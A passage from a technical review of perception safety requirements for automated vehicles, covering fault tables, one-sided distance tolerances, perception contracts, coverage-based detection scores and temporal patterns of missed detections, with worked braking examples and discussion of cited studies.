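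The conditions in a requirement affect what counts as a perception failure. Suppose a bend hides the stationary vehicle until it is 50 m away. Perception then breaks the 60 m rule, although no sensor on the car could have seen the vehicle in time. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a rule that avoids this problem: perception should classify an object correctly within 1 s of its becoming visible to the lidar. (The paper writes such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time.) This rule allows for hidden objects, but it does not protect the car. At 20 m/s the car covers 20 m in that second, so perception could comply and still report the vehicle only at 30 m, too late for the car to stop. The vehicle as a whole would need another requirement, such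 as slowing down before blind bends. Tuncali and colleagues test requirements on both perception and the whole vehicle, and search in simulation for perception failures that lead to failures of the whole vehicle.

### Does collision avoidance need an object's class?

The class row is the most debatable in the table. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that a car can avoid collisions without knowing what the obstacles are. For that task, misclassifying a vehicle is not a fault if the system locates it correctly.

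They treat driving as the task of reaching a destination while staying out of obstacles. Let *x*ₜ be the car's position at time step *t*, *D* the destination, and *O*₁ to *O*ₘ the areas that the obstacles occupy. The car succeeds if it reaches *D* at some step *j* and at every earlier step *t* satisfies

*x*ₜ ∉ *O*₁ and *x*ₜ ∉ *O*₂ and … and *x*ₜ ∉ *O*ₘ

Staying out of every area is the same as staying out of all of them combined:

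*x*ₜ ∉ *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ

The combined area does not show the boundaries between obstacles or what each obstacle is. A planner given the combined area can therefore solve the task without obstacle classes.

The argument is sound for obstacles that stand still. For obstacles that can move, the planner also needs to predict where they will be, and class helps with this, since a cyclist may set off but a lamp post will not. Bansal and colleagues accept that class is valuable for prediction and planning, and claim only that collision avoidance does not strictly require it. Instead of predicting motion from class, their system computes the whole region an obstacle could reach, given its position, speed and maximum acceleration. It assumes a risk of collision if this region overlaps the car's path within the time the car needs to stop. This makes the system more cautious, because the limit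 on acceleration has to hold for any kind of obstacle.

Their minimal requirement is that perception determine the distance to an obstacle within a bounded error, and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting the obstacle. Under this requirement, several entries in the table are no longer faults. These include the wrong class and a distance that is too small, which may make the ride worse but does not make the car hit the obstacle. Perception may even miss a vehicle that is completely hidden behind a wall, as long as it reports the wall. An overestimated distance is still a serious fault.

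A missing obstacle also remains a fault, and Bansal and colleagues concentrate on it because it has contributed to real crashes. They examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect what was in its path: a lorry, a roadside crash barrier and a semi-trailer. In the fourth, in Tempe, the software detected a pedestrian but disregarded her because the class it assigned to her changed. Collision avoidance does not need an obstacle's class, but the Tempe crash shows that a system designed to use the class can turn a wrong class into a missing obstacle.

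### Obstacles that a lidar algorithm is sure to detect

Because so little must be reported, a conventional algorithm is enough, and engineers can analyse it mathematically. In *Perception Simplex*, the neural-network-based software Apollo 5.0 drives the car as usual. A separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that finds obstacles in lidar data. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and the car is on course to hit it, the car brakes.

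A rotating lidar sends out beams at several fixed vertical angles. Depth Clustering works up each vertical column of measured points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On level ground the slope is 0°. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm registers an obstacle.

Whether this works depends on how many beams hit the obstacle. At distance *D*, a beam that points down at an angle *ξ* from a sensor at height *H* is at a height of

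*H* − *D* × tan *ξ*

The main lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, is 2.184 m above the ground. At 60 m, a beam angled 2° downward is 0.09 m above the road, and one angled 1° downward is 1.14 m above it. Both would hit the back of a stationary vehicle 1.5 m tall.

Two hits on an upright surface are always enough to detect it. The slope between them is 90°, while the slope of the ground below is 0°. The slope rises from 0° to 90° in at most two changes, so at least one change is 45° or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam hits, the slope from the last ground point to the hit must exceed the threshold. From these two cases, Bansal and colleagues calculate the height of the shortest obstacle that the algorithm is sure to detect at each distance. For the Waymo lidar, this height is below 0.5 m throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

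A guaranteed detection distance gives a maximum safe speed. If *a* is the car's deceleration, *L* the delay before braking and *D* the distance available for stopping, the speed limit is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For the car in the running example, which brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay and has 60 m to stop, this gives a limit of √(9 + 720) − 3 = 24 m/s, so 20 m/s is safe. In the paper's simulation the limit was only 17.71 m/s, despite stronger brakes (7.5 m/s²) and a delay of 0.01 s. The simulated lidar had half as many beams, and the distance available for stopping works out at about 21 m.

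Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. An automatic count showed that it detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled objects that posed a risk of collision. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or in the wrong place and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no missed obstacles. They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a vehicle in its path. When they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's output, the safety layer was as good at avoiding collisions at speeds below the limit as a car that braked from the start.

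However, the guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and only those above a minimum height that a regulator would have to set. It assumes that beams return from everything solid, which glass or very dark surfaces may prevent. As a rule of thumb, the paper gives a tenfold loss of range in haze and a hundredfold loss in dense fog. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze, and the example car would have to slow to about 7 m/s. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and a mistake there could still remove a real obstacle.

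An object's class matters again when a collision is unavoidable. Bansal and colleagues describe a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo detects the deer, the safety layer does not intervene, even if the car then hits it, because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic. A system that represents only occupied areas cannot distinguish a deer from a child.

### Class requirements from traffic law

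Avoiding collisions is only part of driving. Suppose perception reports a pedestrian waiting at a crossing as a post, in the correct position. A car that drives past hits nobody, so it satisfies the minimal requirement. But traffic law requires the car to let the pedestrian cross, so the misclassification is a fault under a requirement derived from that law.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, derived classification requirements from the German road traffic regulations. They listed every duty of an ordinary car towards each kind of object and merged kinds that involve the same duties. They merged trees and walls, for example, because a car must avoid both and the law gives no other reason to tell them apart. This produced a hierarchy of 39 legal categories. They then added six categories for collision safety.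 For instance, these separate vulnerable road users from other vehicles, and obstacles likely to injure the car's occupants from less harmful ones. They also allowed for road users and animals that may move erratically.

The hierarchy shows how much confusions differ in severity. Mistaking a tree for a pole may have no consequences, while mistaking a person for a pole can be critical. Direction also matters, since it may be worse to mistake a child for a dog than a dog for a child. A measure based on the distance between two classes in the hierarchy would not capture this, because the distance is the same in both directions.

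Mori and colleagues found only four pairs of legal categories where a car that is unsure which applies might safely choose the stricter one. They rejected two of these pairs because a car that misjudges whether it is on a motorway or in a built-up area will also badly misjudge the speed limit. Most other confusions between legal categories lead directly to a breach of the rules.

Existing datasets do not match these categories well. nuScenes, the most detailed driving dataset for object detection that Mori and colleagues considered, has 23 classes. Some legal categories are also places, which a detector cannot enclose in a box. The hierarchy is incomplete, since it does not separate the many kinds of traffic sign or include the state of traffic lights. It is based on one country's law, and Mori and colleagues have not tested whether it improves driving.

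The two approaches are compatible because they concern different tasks. A developer can require position and distance for emergency braking, and also require an object's class for the duties that depend on it. A wrong class is then a fault in the function that obeys traffic law but not in the braking function.

### Tracing requirements down to a neural network

A developer still needs more than a table of output faults to decide how to train or test a network. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a car that must identify all stop signs in time to stop comfortably. It is hard to derive and justify, step by step, what data the network needs or how accurate it must be from that requirement.

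Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempted this for a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on an American highway at 31 m/s. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, and a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre. The requirements form a chain:

| Level | Requirement |
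|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in lateral position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 s |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Network | Mean squared error of correct detections below 0.66 m |

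Shahbeigi and colleagues add requirements on the lane-detection component, between those on perception and those on the network. These cover missed markings, false markings and long runs of errors. A table links each requirement to the one above it and to the reasons for deriving it. They also divide the operating conditions into parts, such as sun and rain, and attach requirements to each part until the requirements together cover the whole operational design domain.

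This record makes weak steps easy to find. For errors that persist from frame to frame, the calculation gives a maximum error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues then relax the accuracy to 0.889, citing other safeguards in the system and validation results that they do not report. The relaxed value permits about four times as many errors, but the limits on recall and precision are still derived from the stricter one. The last requirement limits mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m that the perception requirement permits. The paper shows clearly how the requirements are linked, but these problems make its numbers less reliable. It leaves the full derivations to later work.

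Practitioners have similar difficulties. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews held in 2021 and 2022 with 19 people from five companies, recruited mostly through contacts in the Swedish car industry. Participants could often estimate the accuracy a vehicle function needed, but found it much harder to work out what this meant for the training data and its labels. One asked whether a recall of 100% would be good enough if precision were only 50%. When a system missed its targets, participants struggled to find out which module was responsible, because modules that worked alone could still behave strangely together.

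Some participants doubted that developers could begin with requirements at all. One considered it impossible to capture the behaviour of an automated vehicle by breaking down requirements in the classical way. Their teams instead start with rough requirements, test the system in many scenarios and refine the requirements as they learn what the car should do. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, and the sample is too small to show how common this practice is, but they suggest that developers revise a fault table throughout a project.

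### Whether a fault taxonomy can be complete

Analysts can make a complete list of faults for a single clause of a requirement. For example, an object is either in the object list or not, and a reported distance is either within tolerance, too large or too small. If analysts go through every property this way, they will cover every kind of single error in the object list.

Combinations are harder to cover. The table for the stationary vehicle has 13 rows, which make 78 pairs, and some pairs are dangerous even though neither fault is dangerous alone. Suppose the vehicle first appears four frames late, which costs the car 8 m, and the list takes an extra 0.5 s to reach the planner, which costs 10 m. Either delay alone leaves the car at least 50 m to stop, but together they leave 42 m, which is less than the 43.3 m it needs. Molloy and McDermid recognise the risk of a "combinatorial explosion"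 and suggest limiting it by choosing a suitable level of detail and skipping guide words that repeat earlier results. This keeps the analysis manageable, but analysts may skip a combination that matters.

Missing requirements are the more serious gap. The table depends on someone having thought of a stationary vehicle in the lane. If no requirement mentions a loose wheel or a fallen cable, failing to report one violates no clause, so the table omits that failure. *Perception Simplex* helps by defining an obstacle broadly, as anything solid above a certain height. This definition doesn't help with a cable too thin for the lidar to detect, or with duties that depend on what an object is.

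Testing finds some of the missing requirements, but developers cannot easily tell when they have tested enough. A participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues asked how to measure whether the data cover enough variety among children, and whether to group the children by their size in the image or by their surroundings. Another participant expected cars to meet situations that nobody had predicted.

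Molloy and McDermid propose building up knowledge across the industry, as aviation does. Aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design is new. The Airbus A380's main landing gear, for example, has actively steered wheels, so engineers had to add the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line. Carmakers could likewise share fault tables for common functions such as cruise control, and extend them whenever a new sensor, operating mode or crash reveals a fault the tables lack.

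## How much error a requirement can tolerate

In the fault table for the stationary vehicle, a reported distance is wrong only if it lies outside tolerance, but the table does not give a value for that tolerance. A developer can calculate one from how the rest of the car uses the distance.

### Five metres in one direction

Suppose the planner starts braking when the reported distance to the stationary vehicle falls to 48.3 m. The car needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so with perfect perception it stops 5 m short. If perception reports every distance *e* metres too large, the planner brakes at a true distance of 48.3 − *e*, and the gap that remains when the car stops is

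48.3 − *e* − 43.3 = 5 − *e*

Overestimating the distance by 3 m leaves a gap of 2 m. If the overestimate exceeds 5 m, the car hits the vehicle ahead. Underestimating the distance by 5 m only makes the car brake early, at 53.3 m, and stop 10 m from the vehicle. Larger underestimates may annoy passengers and surprise drivers behind, but they don't cause a collision with the vehicle ahead.

The tolerance is therefore one-sided, and an average error can hide this. Two detectors may both be wrong by 6 m on average, but one that always reports the vehicle too close never causes this collision, while one that always reports it too far away causes it every time.

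The tolerance also depends on the situation. In general, it is the distance at which the planner brakes minus the distance the car needs to stop. With the braking point fixed at 48.3 m, small changes in speed or grip have a large effect:

| Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Tolerable overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 13.3 m | 35 m |
| 20 m/s | 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 5 m |
| 21 m/s | 6 m/s² | 47.3 m | about 1 m |
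| 20 m/s | 5.5 m/s² | 46.4 m | about 2 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50 m | none |

A better planner would adapt its braking point to speed and grip and always keep 5 m in reserve. Even then, perception would need greater relative accuracy at higher speeds. Five metres is 38% of the stopping distance at 10 m/s, 12% at 20 m/s and under 6% at 30 m/s, so a sensor whose errors grow with distance will exceed the tolerance at high speed first. Other imperfections use up the same reserve. The car receives a new distance only every 2 m of travel, so braking may start up to 2 m late, and a careful developer would allow a perception error of only 3 m. The duration of an error also matters, but these calculations assume a constant error.

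The tolerable error in speed depends on the planner's assumptions. Suppose perception reports the right distance to the stationary vehicle but reports that it is moving slowly forward. A planner that expects the vehicle to hold its speed underestimates the closing speed and brakes too late. An error of 1.3 m/s uses up the 5 m. A more cautious planner assumes that the vehicle ahead could brake at 6 m/s² at any moment. A vehicle moving at *u* would then travel only another *u*²/12 metres before stopping, so the planner brakes only slightly later, and the car can tolerate a speed error of up to 7.7 m/s. An error of 3 m/s is therefore a fault with the first planner but harmless with the second.

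### Published limits on position and speed

Czarnecki and Salay set limits on perception according to the driving scenario. They derive these limits from a hazard analysis that considers the crash risk from a wrong perceptual decision and whether that risk is reasonable. For example, missing slight roughness in the road affects only comfort, but missing a big pothole affects safety.

Czarnecki and Salay's position paper sets limits on uncertainty instead of error, because nobody knows the true distance while the car is driving. Engineers can estimate from tests how widely the errors scatter and correct any constant bias they find. Suppose the errors in distance follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m. Without bias, about 0.6% of reports overestimate the distance by more than the 5 m tolerance. If the detector also places vehicles 1 m too far away on average, the share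 rises to 2.3%. Subtracting 3 m from the unbiased reports would reduce it to about 0.003%, but the car would brake earlier. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) give error thresholds for a monitor they designed. It is meant for cars whose planners follow safe-distance rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the gap a car must keep. They consider position errors of about 1 m critical, because such an error can make a vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. For speed, they use about 3 m/s, a typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. They also warn that no universal threshold is possible, since the situation determines which errors are safe. The running example supports this, as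 3 m/s is more than twice the error the first planner tolerates and less than half of what the second does.

The monitor compares the object list with lidar measurements and checks whether each object's motion is physically plausible. Buerkle and colleagues tested it by adding errors to correct object lists from the driving simulator CARLA. It reliably detected objects reported 0.7 m too far away when lidar points were sorted into cells 0.5 m wide. It is much less reliable when an object is reported too close, because the reported box may still overlap the real object's edge. The researchers accept this because a car drives more cautiously when it underestimates the distance to an obstacle.

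The monitor caught sudden errors in speed above 2 m/s, because they imply an impossible acceleration, but it caught constant errors only above 6 m/s. Between two updates 0.1 s apart, a constant error of 3 m/s shifts an object's predicted position by just 0.3 m, which measurement noise can hide. If perception steadily reported a stationary vehicle as moving at 4 m/s, the monitor would therefore probably miss the error, and a car with the first planner would hit the vehicle.

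### Perception contracts

Control engineers have a more general way to set such limits. A *perception contract* specifies, for each true state of a vehicle, the set of outputs that perception may report. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract *M* by two conditions:

- *Conformance:* for every state *x* and every environment *e* under consideration, the actual output *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in the set *M*(*x*).
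- *Correctness:* if the controller receives any output from *M*(*x*) at each step, the vehicle never leaves its safe states.

Conformance and correctness together guarantee safety, regardless of how the neural network works inside. In the running example, a contract could allow any reported distance that is less than 5 m too large. The braking calculation establishes correctness, and tests have to establish conformance. Allowing a larger set of outputs makes it easier for perception to conform but harder for the controller to remain safe.

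With more complex controllers, a computer has to find the limits. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a simulated car that keeps to its lane. A network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and a controller steers accordingly. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into regions.
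2. In each region, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. This captures any bias.
3. Find the estimate closest to the typical one that would make the controller take the car out of its permitted states at the next step. The distance to this estimate limits how far the network may stray.

The result is a safe radius for each region, which engineers can compare with the network's behaviour. In the best cases, over 90% of the network's estimates fell within the radius, but in some regions the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poor match to their strict requirement that the car's deviation from its path never grow from one step to the next. An estimate outside the radius may still be harmless. The radius is also the same in every direction, so it has to be small enough for the most dangerous one. For the stationary vehicle, a 5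 m radius around the true distance would forbid underestimating the distance by 6 m, even though that error is harmless.

Li and colleagues also search for the environments in which a contract holds. They simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to land from 2.3 km away. If their algorithm cannot prove that the aircraft stays within its approach corridor, it divides the starting positions into smaller sets and removes lighting conditions in which the position estimates are poor. After 12 rounds, it found a range of conditions with a provable contract. All 30 test landings in this range succeeded, while 8 of 10 landings outside it failed. One of the excluded conditions had nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun hid the runway markings from the network. The same sun angle caused no problem in somewhat dimmer light, so a simple limit on brightness would have missed this condition.

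The proof depends on full conformance, which tests of a neural network cannot establish. Li and colleagues set a target of at least 90% conformance with 99.9% confidence, which required about 34,000 samples, and measured 92.4%. For a racing drone with less reliable perception, they lowered the target to 70%. One of the 30 test landings left the region the proof predicted, though it remained within the safety corridor. A contract of this kind proves that the controller tolerates errors up to a certain size, but provides only statistical evidence that errors stay below that size. This evidence assumes that operating conditions resemble those in the samples.

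Contracts can also help while a car is driving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse the mapping by training a second neural network to generate the set of true states that could have led to the reported one. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in this set. If perception reports the stationary vehicle at 50 m and the set ranges from 44 to 53 m, the car brakes as if the distance were 44 m. This uses the one-sided tolerance because it moves every estimate in the safe direction, and moves it further when perception is less certain.

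Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios:

| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
| Neural networks with correction | 42 |

The car was safe without correction only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. In the 33 that the correction made safe, the added caution made the car take only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The researchers traced the 12 remaining failures to states outside the generated set. In separate tests, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The researchers chose the five bad-weather conditions for their difficulty, so the results do not show how often the correction would prevent a crash in ordinary driving.

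### Covering the real object

A contract requires a model of the vehicle and its controller. Developers who train or select a detector often have neither, but they can still use the fact that some errors are safer than others.

The usual overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the volume that the reported and real boxes share by the volume they cover together. It treats errors in all directions alike. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, propose a different criterion, called "uncompromising spatial constraints". Seen from the automated vehicle, the reported box must completely cover the real object. This involves two conditions:

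- In the camera's view, the outline of the reported box must enclose the outline of the real one. The score for this is the share of the real outline that the reported one covers.
- Seen from above, the nearest point of the reported box must be no farther away than that of the real box, and the sides that face the vehicle must not cross. The score compares the distances to three points on each box: the nearest, the leftmost and the rightmost. For each point, it divides the real distance by the reported one, or takes 1 if the reported point is closer. The geometric mean of the three values is the distance ratio.

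The second condition is necessary because a box that is too large and too far away can still cover the object in the image. The USC score is the product of the two scores and has a maximum of 1.

Suppose the rear of the stationary vehicle is 40 m away. The vehicle is 4.5 m long, and the detector reports a box of the right size 2 m too near or too far. For a camera level with the vehicle's roof, the scores are approximately:

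| Reported distance to the rear | IoU | Coverage in the image | Distance ratio | USC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 m | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 42 m | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

IoU cannot distinguish the two errors, while USC penalises only the dangerous one. However, USC is stricter than the braking calculation requires. The box at 42 m violates the criterion, although the car would still stop 3 m short with a 2 m overestimate. USC tolerates no overestimate because it does not account for the car's braking reserve. Liao and colleagues do not say what score would be good enough for deployment.

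To test whether the score predicts crashes, they simulated a car parking itself while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car brakes fully if the detector reports an object within braking range. They ran each of 12 detectors 100 times and compared the collision rates with four scores. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises missed and false detections, and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds errors in properties such as position, size and speed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the collision rate followed a straight line exactly.

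| Score | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over object classes | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and USC | 0.925 |

USC alone did hardly better than NDS. Liao and colleagues say the combination did better because USC assesses only objects the detector has found, and in some runs the detector missed the pedestrian entirely. The evidence is promising but limited. Ten of the 12 detectors were retrained versions of the same model, and all were tested in the same kind of situation. Even if the 12 detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.925, and from about 0.43 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.806.

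USC is also limited as a training goal because the score stays at 1 once a box covers the object, even if the box is much too large or too near. Liao and colleagues (2026) therefore use a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of the real object closest to the car. They added it to the training of SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from sensor data. On the nuScenes recordings, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%.

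The weighted measure also revealed a weakness in detectors that combine a car's lidar with roadside lidar. One such detector scored 67.5% on ordinary overlap from the car's viewpoint, compared with 57.0% for the car's lidar alone. Its lead almost disappeared with the weighted overlap, at 55.8% to 55.1%. Liao and colleagues conclude that the combined detector tends to place objects slightly too far from the car. Adding roadside data improved its overall accuracy but shifted some of its errors in this dangerous direction.

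All these scores require the true position of each object, which is available only for labelled recordings and simulations. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a USC-based risk during driving by comparing the detector's output with objects from a separate depth estimate, computed from the same camera image. In ordinary scenes, the depth method found only 37% of the labelled objects, while the detector it was meant to check found 48%. The depth method can warn of a discrepancy but is too unreliable to enforce a tolerance.

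### Human performance as a reference

Some requirements concern the input to perception instead of its output, such as how much blur, darkness or noise a detector must tolerate. Human performance can provide a reference for these limits, which braking distances do not directly determine. Developers can show people increasingly degraded images of pedestrians and record the level of degradation at which viewers begin to miss the pedestrians. The detector is then required to remain reliable at least up to that level.

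Mori and Peters derived pass/fail criteria for detectors from human perception. Liao and colleagues see this work as evidence that such an analysis is feasible, but note that some of its considerations may be too complicated, as Mori and Peters also report.

Human performance is a plausible minimum, because a detector that misses a pedestrian whom anyone could see is hard to defend. But matching human performance does not guarantee that the car is safe. In thick fog, a detector may report a stationary vehicle as early as a person could see it and still leave the car too little room to stop. A careful driver would slow down in the fog, so the comparison with humans has to cover how they choose their speed as well as how well they recognise objects.

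## How long an error may last

The braking calculation for the stationary vehicle assumed a constant error, but a detector often misses an object in one frame and finds it in the next. The effect depends on how many frames in a row it misses. The example car travels 2 m per frame and needs 43.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If perception misses the vehicle at 60 m and reports it one frame later, the car still has 58 m in which to stop. After eight misses in a row, perception reports the vehicle at 44 m, and a planner that brakes at once stops the car 0.7 m short of it. After nine misses, only 42 m remain, and the car hits the vehicle at 4 m/s. After twelve, the impact speed is 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

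A tracker does not help here because it can fill in missed detections only for an object it is already tracking, and the perception system has not yet detected this vehicle.

### Independent and correlated misses

A detector that misses a vehicle in one frame is likely to miss it in the next, because successive frames are only 0.1 s apart and show almost the same scene. Low sun or an unusual paint colour that causes one miss is usually still present in the next frame. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 5% of frames, and another miss follows a miss with probability 0.8. The probability that it misses all nine frames from 60 m onwards is then 0.05 × 0.8⁸, about 0.8%. If each miss were independent of the one before, the probability would be 0.05⁹, about 2 in a trillion.

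In the most extreme case, the detector never sees one vehicle in 20 and always sees the other 19. All three detectors have the same miss rate per frame:

| Pattern of misses | Misses per frame | Probability of nine in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 2 in a trillion |
| A miss follows a miss with probability 0.8 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Always the same vehicles | 5% | 5% |

Developers can therefore infer very little about the risk of a crash in this situation from a per-frame accuracy of 95%. It is also a poor guide to improving the detector. In the second case, halving the miss rate to 2.5% only halves the probability of nine misses in a row, to 0.4%. Reducing the probability that one miss follows another from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts that probability to 0.02%, even if the overall miss rate stays at 5%. To find out how misses cluster, developers have to test the detector on continuous recordings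 and count the runs of misses, because a test set of unrelated single images contains no runs.

### Error sequences and patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, replace the single step that stands for a perception fault in ISO 21448 with a sequence of errors. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) uses three main terms:

- An *error sequence* is a series of errors that a component makes over time. It is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour.
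- A *hazardous error pattern* specifies a class of hazardous error sequences by their size and timing. For example, it may set a total time for which the detector misses an obstacle, in one gap or several.
- A *hazardous behaviour pattern* specifies how far, and for how long, the vehicle must depart from its intended behaviour to be dangerous.

In the running example, a hazardous error pattern is "the vehicle is missing from nine or more consecutive frames, starting at 60 m". Patterns can also form a chain, in which a sequence of perception errors leads to a sequence of prediction errors and then to a sequence of planning errors. A companion method, MoSAFE, derives the patterns by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour.

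Czarnecki and Kuwajima illustrate the model with a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s. It brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop 5 m short of the vehicle after 15 s. If the car fails to detect the vehicle for a while, it stops braking and may speed up again. When it detects the vehicle again, it can compensate by braking harder, up to 8 m/s². It crashes only if it would have to brake harder than that to stop in time.

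The timing of an interruption matters as well as its length. In one of their examples, two interruptions totalling 4 s lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 s at the worst moment has the same effect. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a theorem, whose proof they leave out, that a single interruption can always replace several and cause a faster impact. The total duration therefore sets an upper limit on the impact speed, and with it on severity, here the injury class of belted people in the front seats:

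| Total interruption | Highest impact speed | Worst injury class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash | – |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

At ten frames per second, a crash requires at least 19 missed frames out of 150. An interruption only 1.6 s longer than the shortest dangerous one could cause life-threatening injuries. The pattern "19 or more misses" also includes many harmless sequences, such as short gaps early in the approach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this because an upper limit on how often the pattern occurs is also an upper limit on how often crashes occur.

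A long error can be harmless if it is small. If the same car brakes 14% less than it should throughout the approach, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because it keeps recalculating how hard to brake. If it brakes 50% less, it still overshoots by less than 2 m, well within its 5 m reserve. By their formula, a car would brake 50% less than it should if it underestimated its own speed by 29%. A fault model that counted any error lasting several seconds as hazardous would misclassify this one.

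STEAM also sorts the conditions of a driving scenario by whether they affect the system's input and by whether they affect the harm that hazardous behaviour can cause.

| | Affects harm | Does not affect harm |
|---|---|---|
| Affects the input | An obstacle in the lane | The obstacle's colour |
| Does not affect the input | Road friction | Analysts can ignore these conditions |

Analysts need only the conditions that affect harm to judge how severe a behaviour is. They add the remaining conditions that affect the input when they investigate how perception causes the behaviour. This separation is useful for conditions such as friction. If a slippery road reduces the example car's braking to 5.5 m/s², the car can tolerate only six missed frames instead of eight, even though the detector works as well as before.

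Triggering conditions always affect the input, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers can always identify them. A network may miss an object because of image noise or a background that nobody can describe in words. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing the input conditions into groups, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measuring how often a hazardous error pattern occurs in each group. This gives a statistical limit on the risk without explaining individual misses.

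### Nine misses and five more

Salay and colleagues worked out such a pattern for an existing driving system in the "stopped car ahead" scenario. The system's car approaches the stopped car at 40 km/h, and the worst point for it to stop braking is 19.65 m away. If it accelerates as hard as it can from there, a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 s, or five frames. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss it in at least 14 frames for this to happen.

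Their hazardous pattern is 14 or more misses, consecutive or not, during an approach of at most 55 frames. This definition is cautious, since two separate runs of nine misses add up to 18 but do not cause a crash.

The detector, a lidar network called PointPillars, missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error. They then assumed independent misses, so that for a miss rate *p* the probability of the pattern is at most

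P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 55

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55. The result is about 0.001% for uncrowded scenes and 0.2% for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, this gives about one approach in 10,000. Nearly 90% of this estimate comes from crowded scenes, although the detector did slightly better in them, because a sample of 67 frames leaves so much uncertainty.

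The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame too. If 1% of stopped cars were of this kind, at least 1% of approaches would contain the pattern, which is 100 times the calculated limit.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* reuses the scenario but treats every frame in which the system misses the stopped car as hazardous. This avoids any assumption about runs of misses, but it is far too strict to separate dangerous approaches from safe ones. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, 94% of 55-frame approaches contain at least one.

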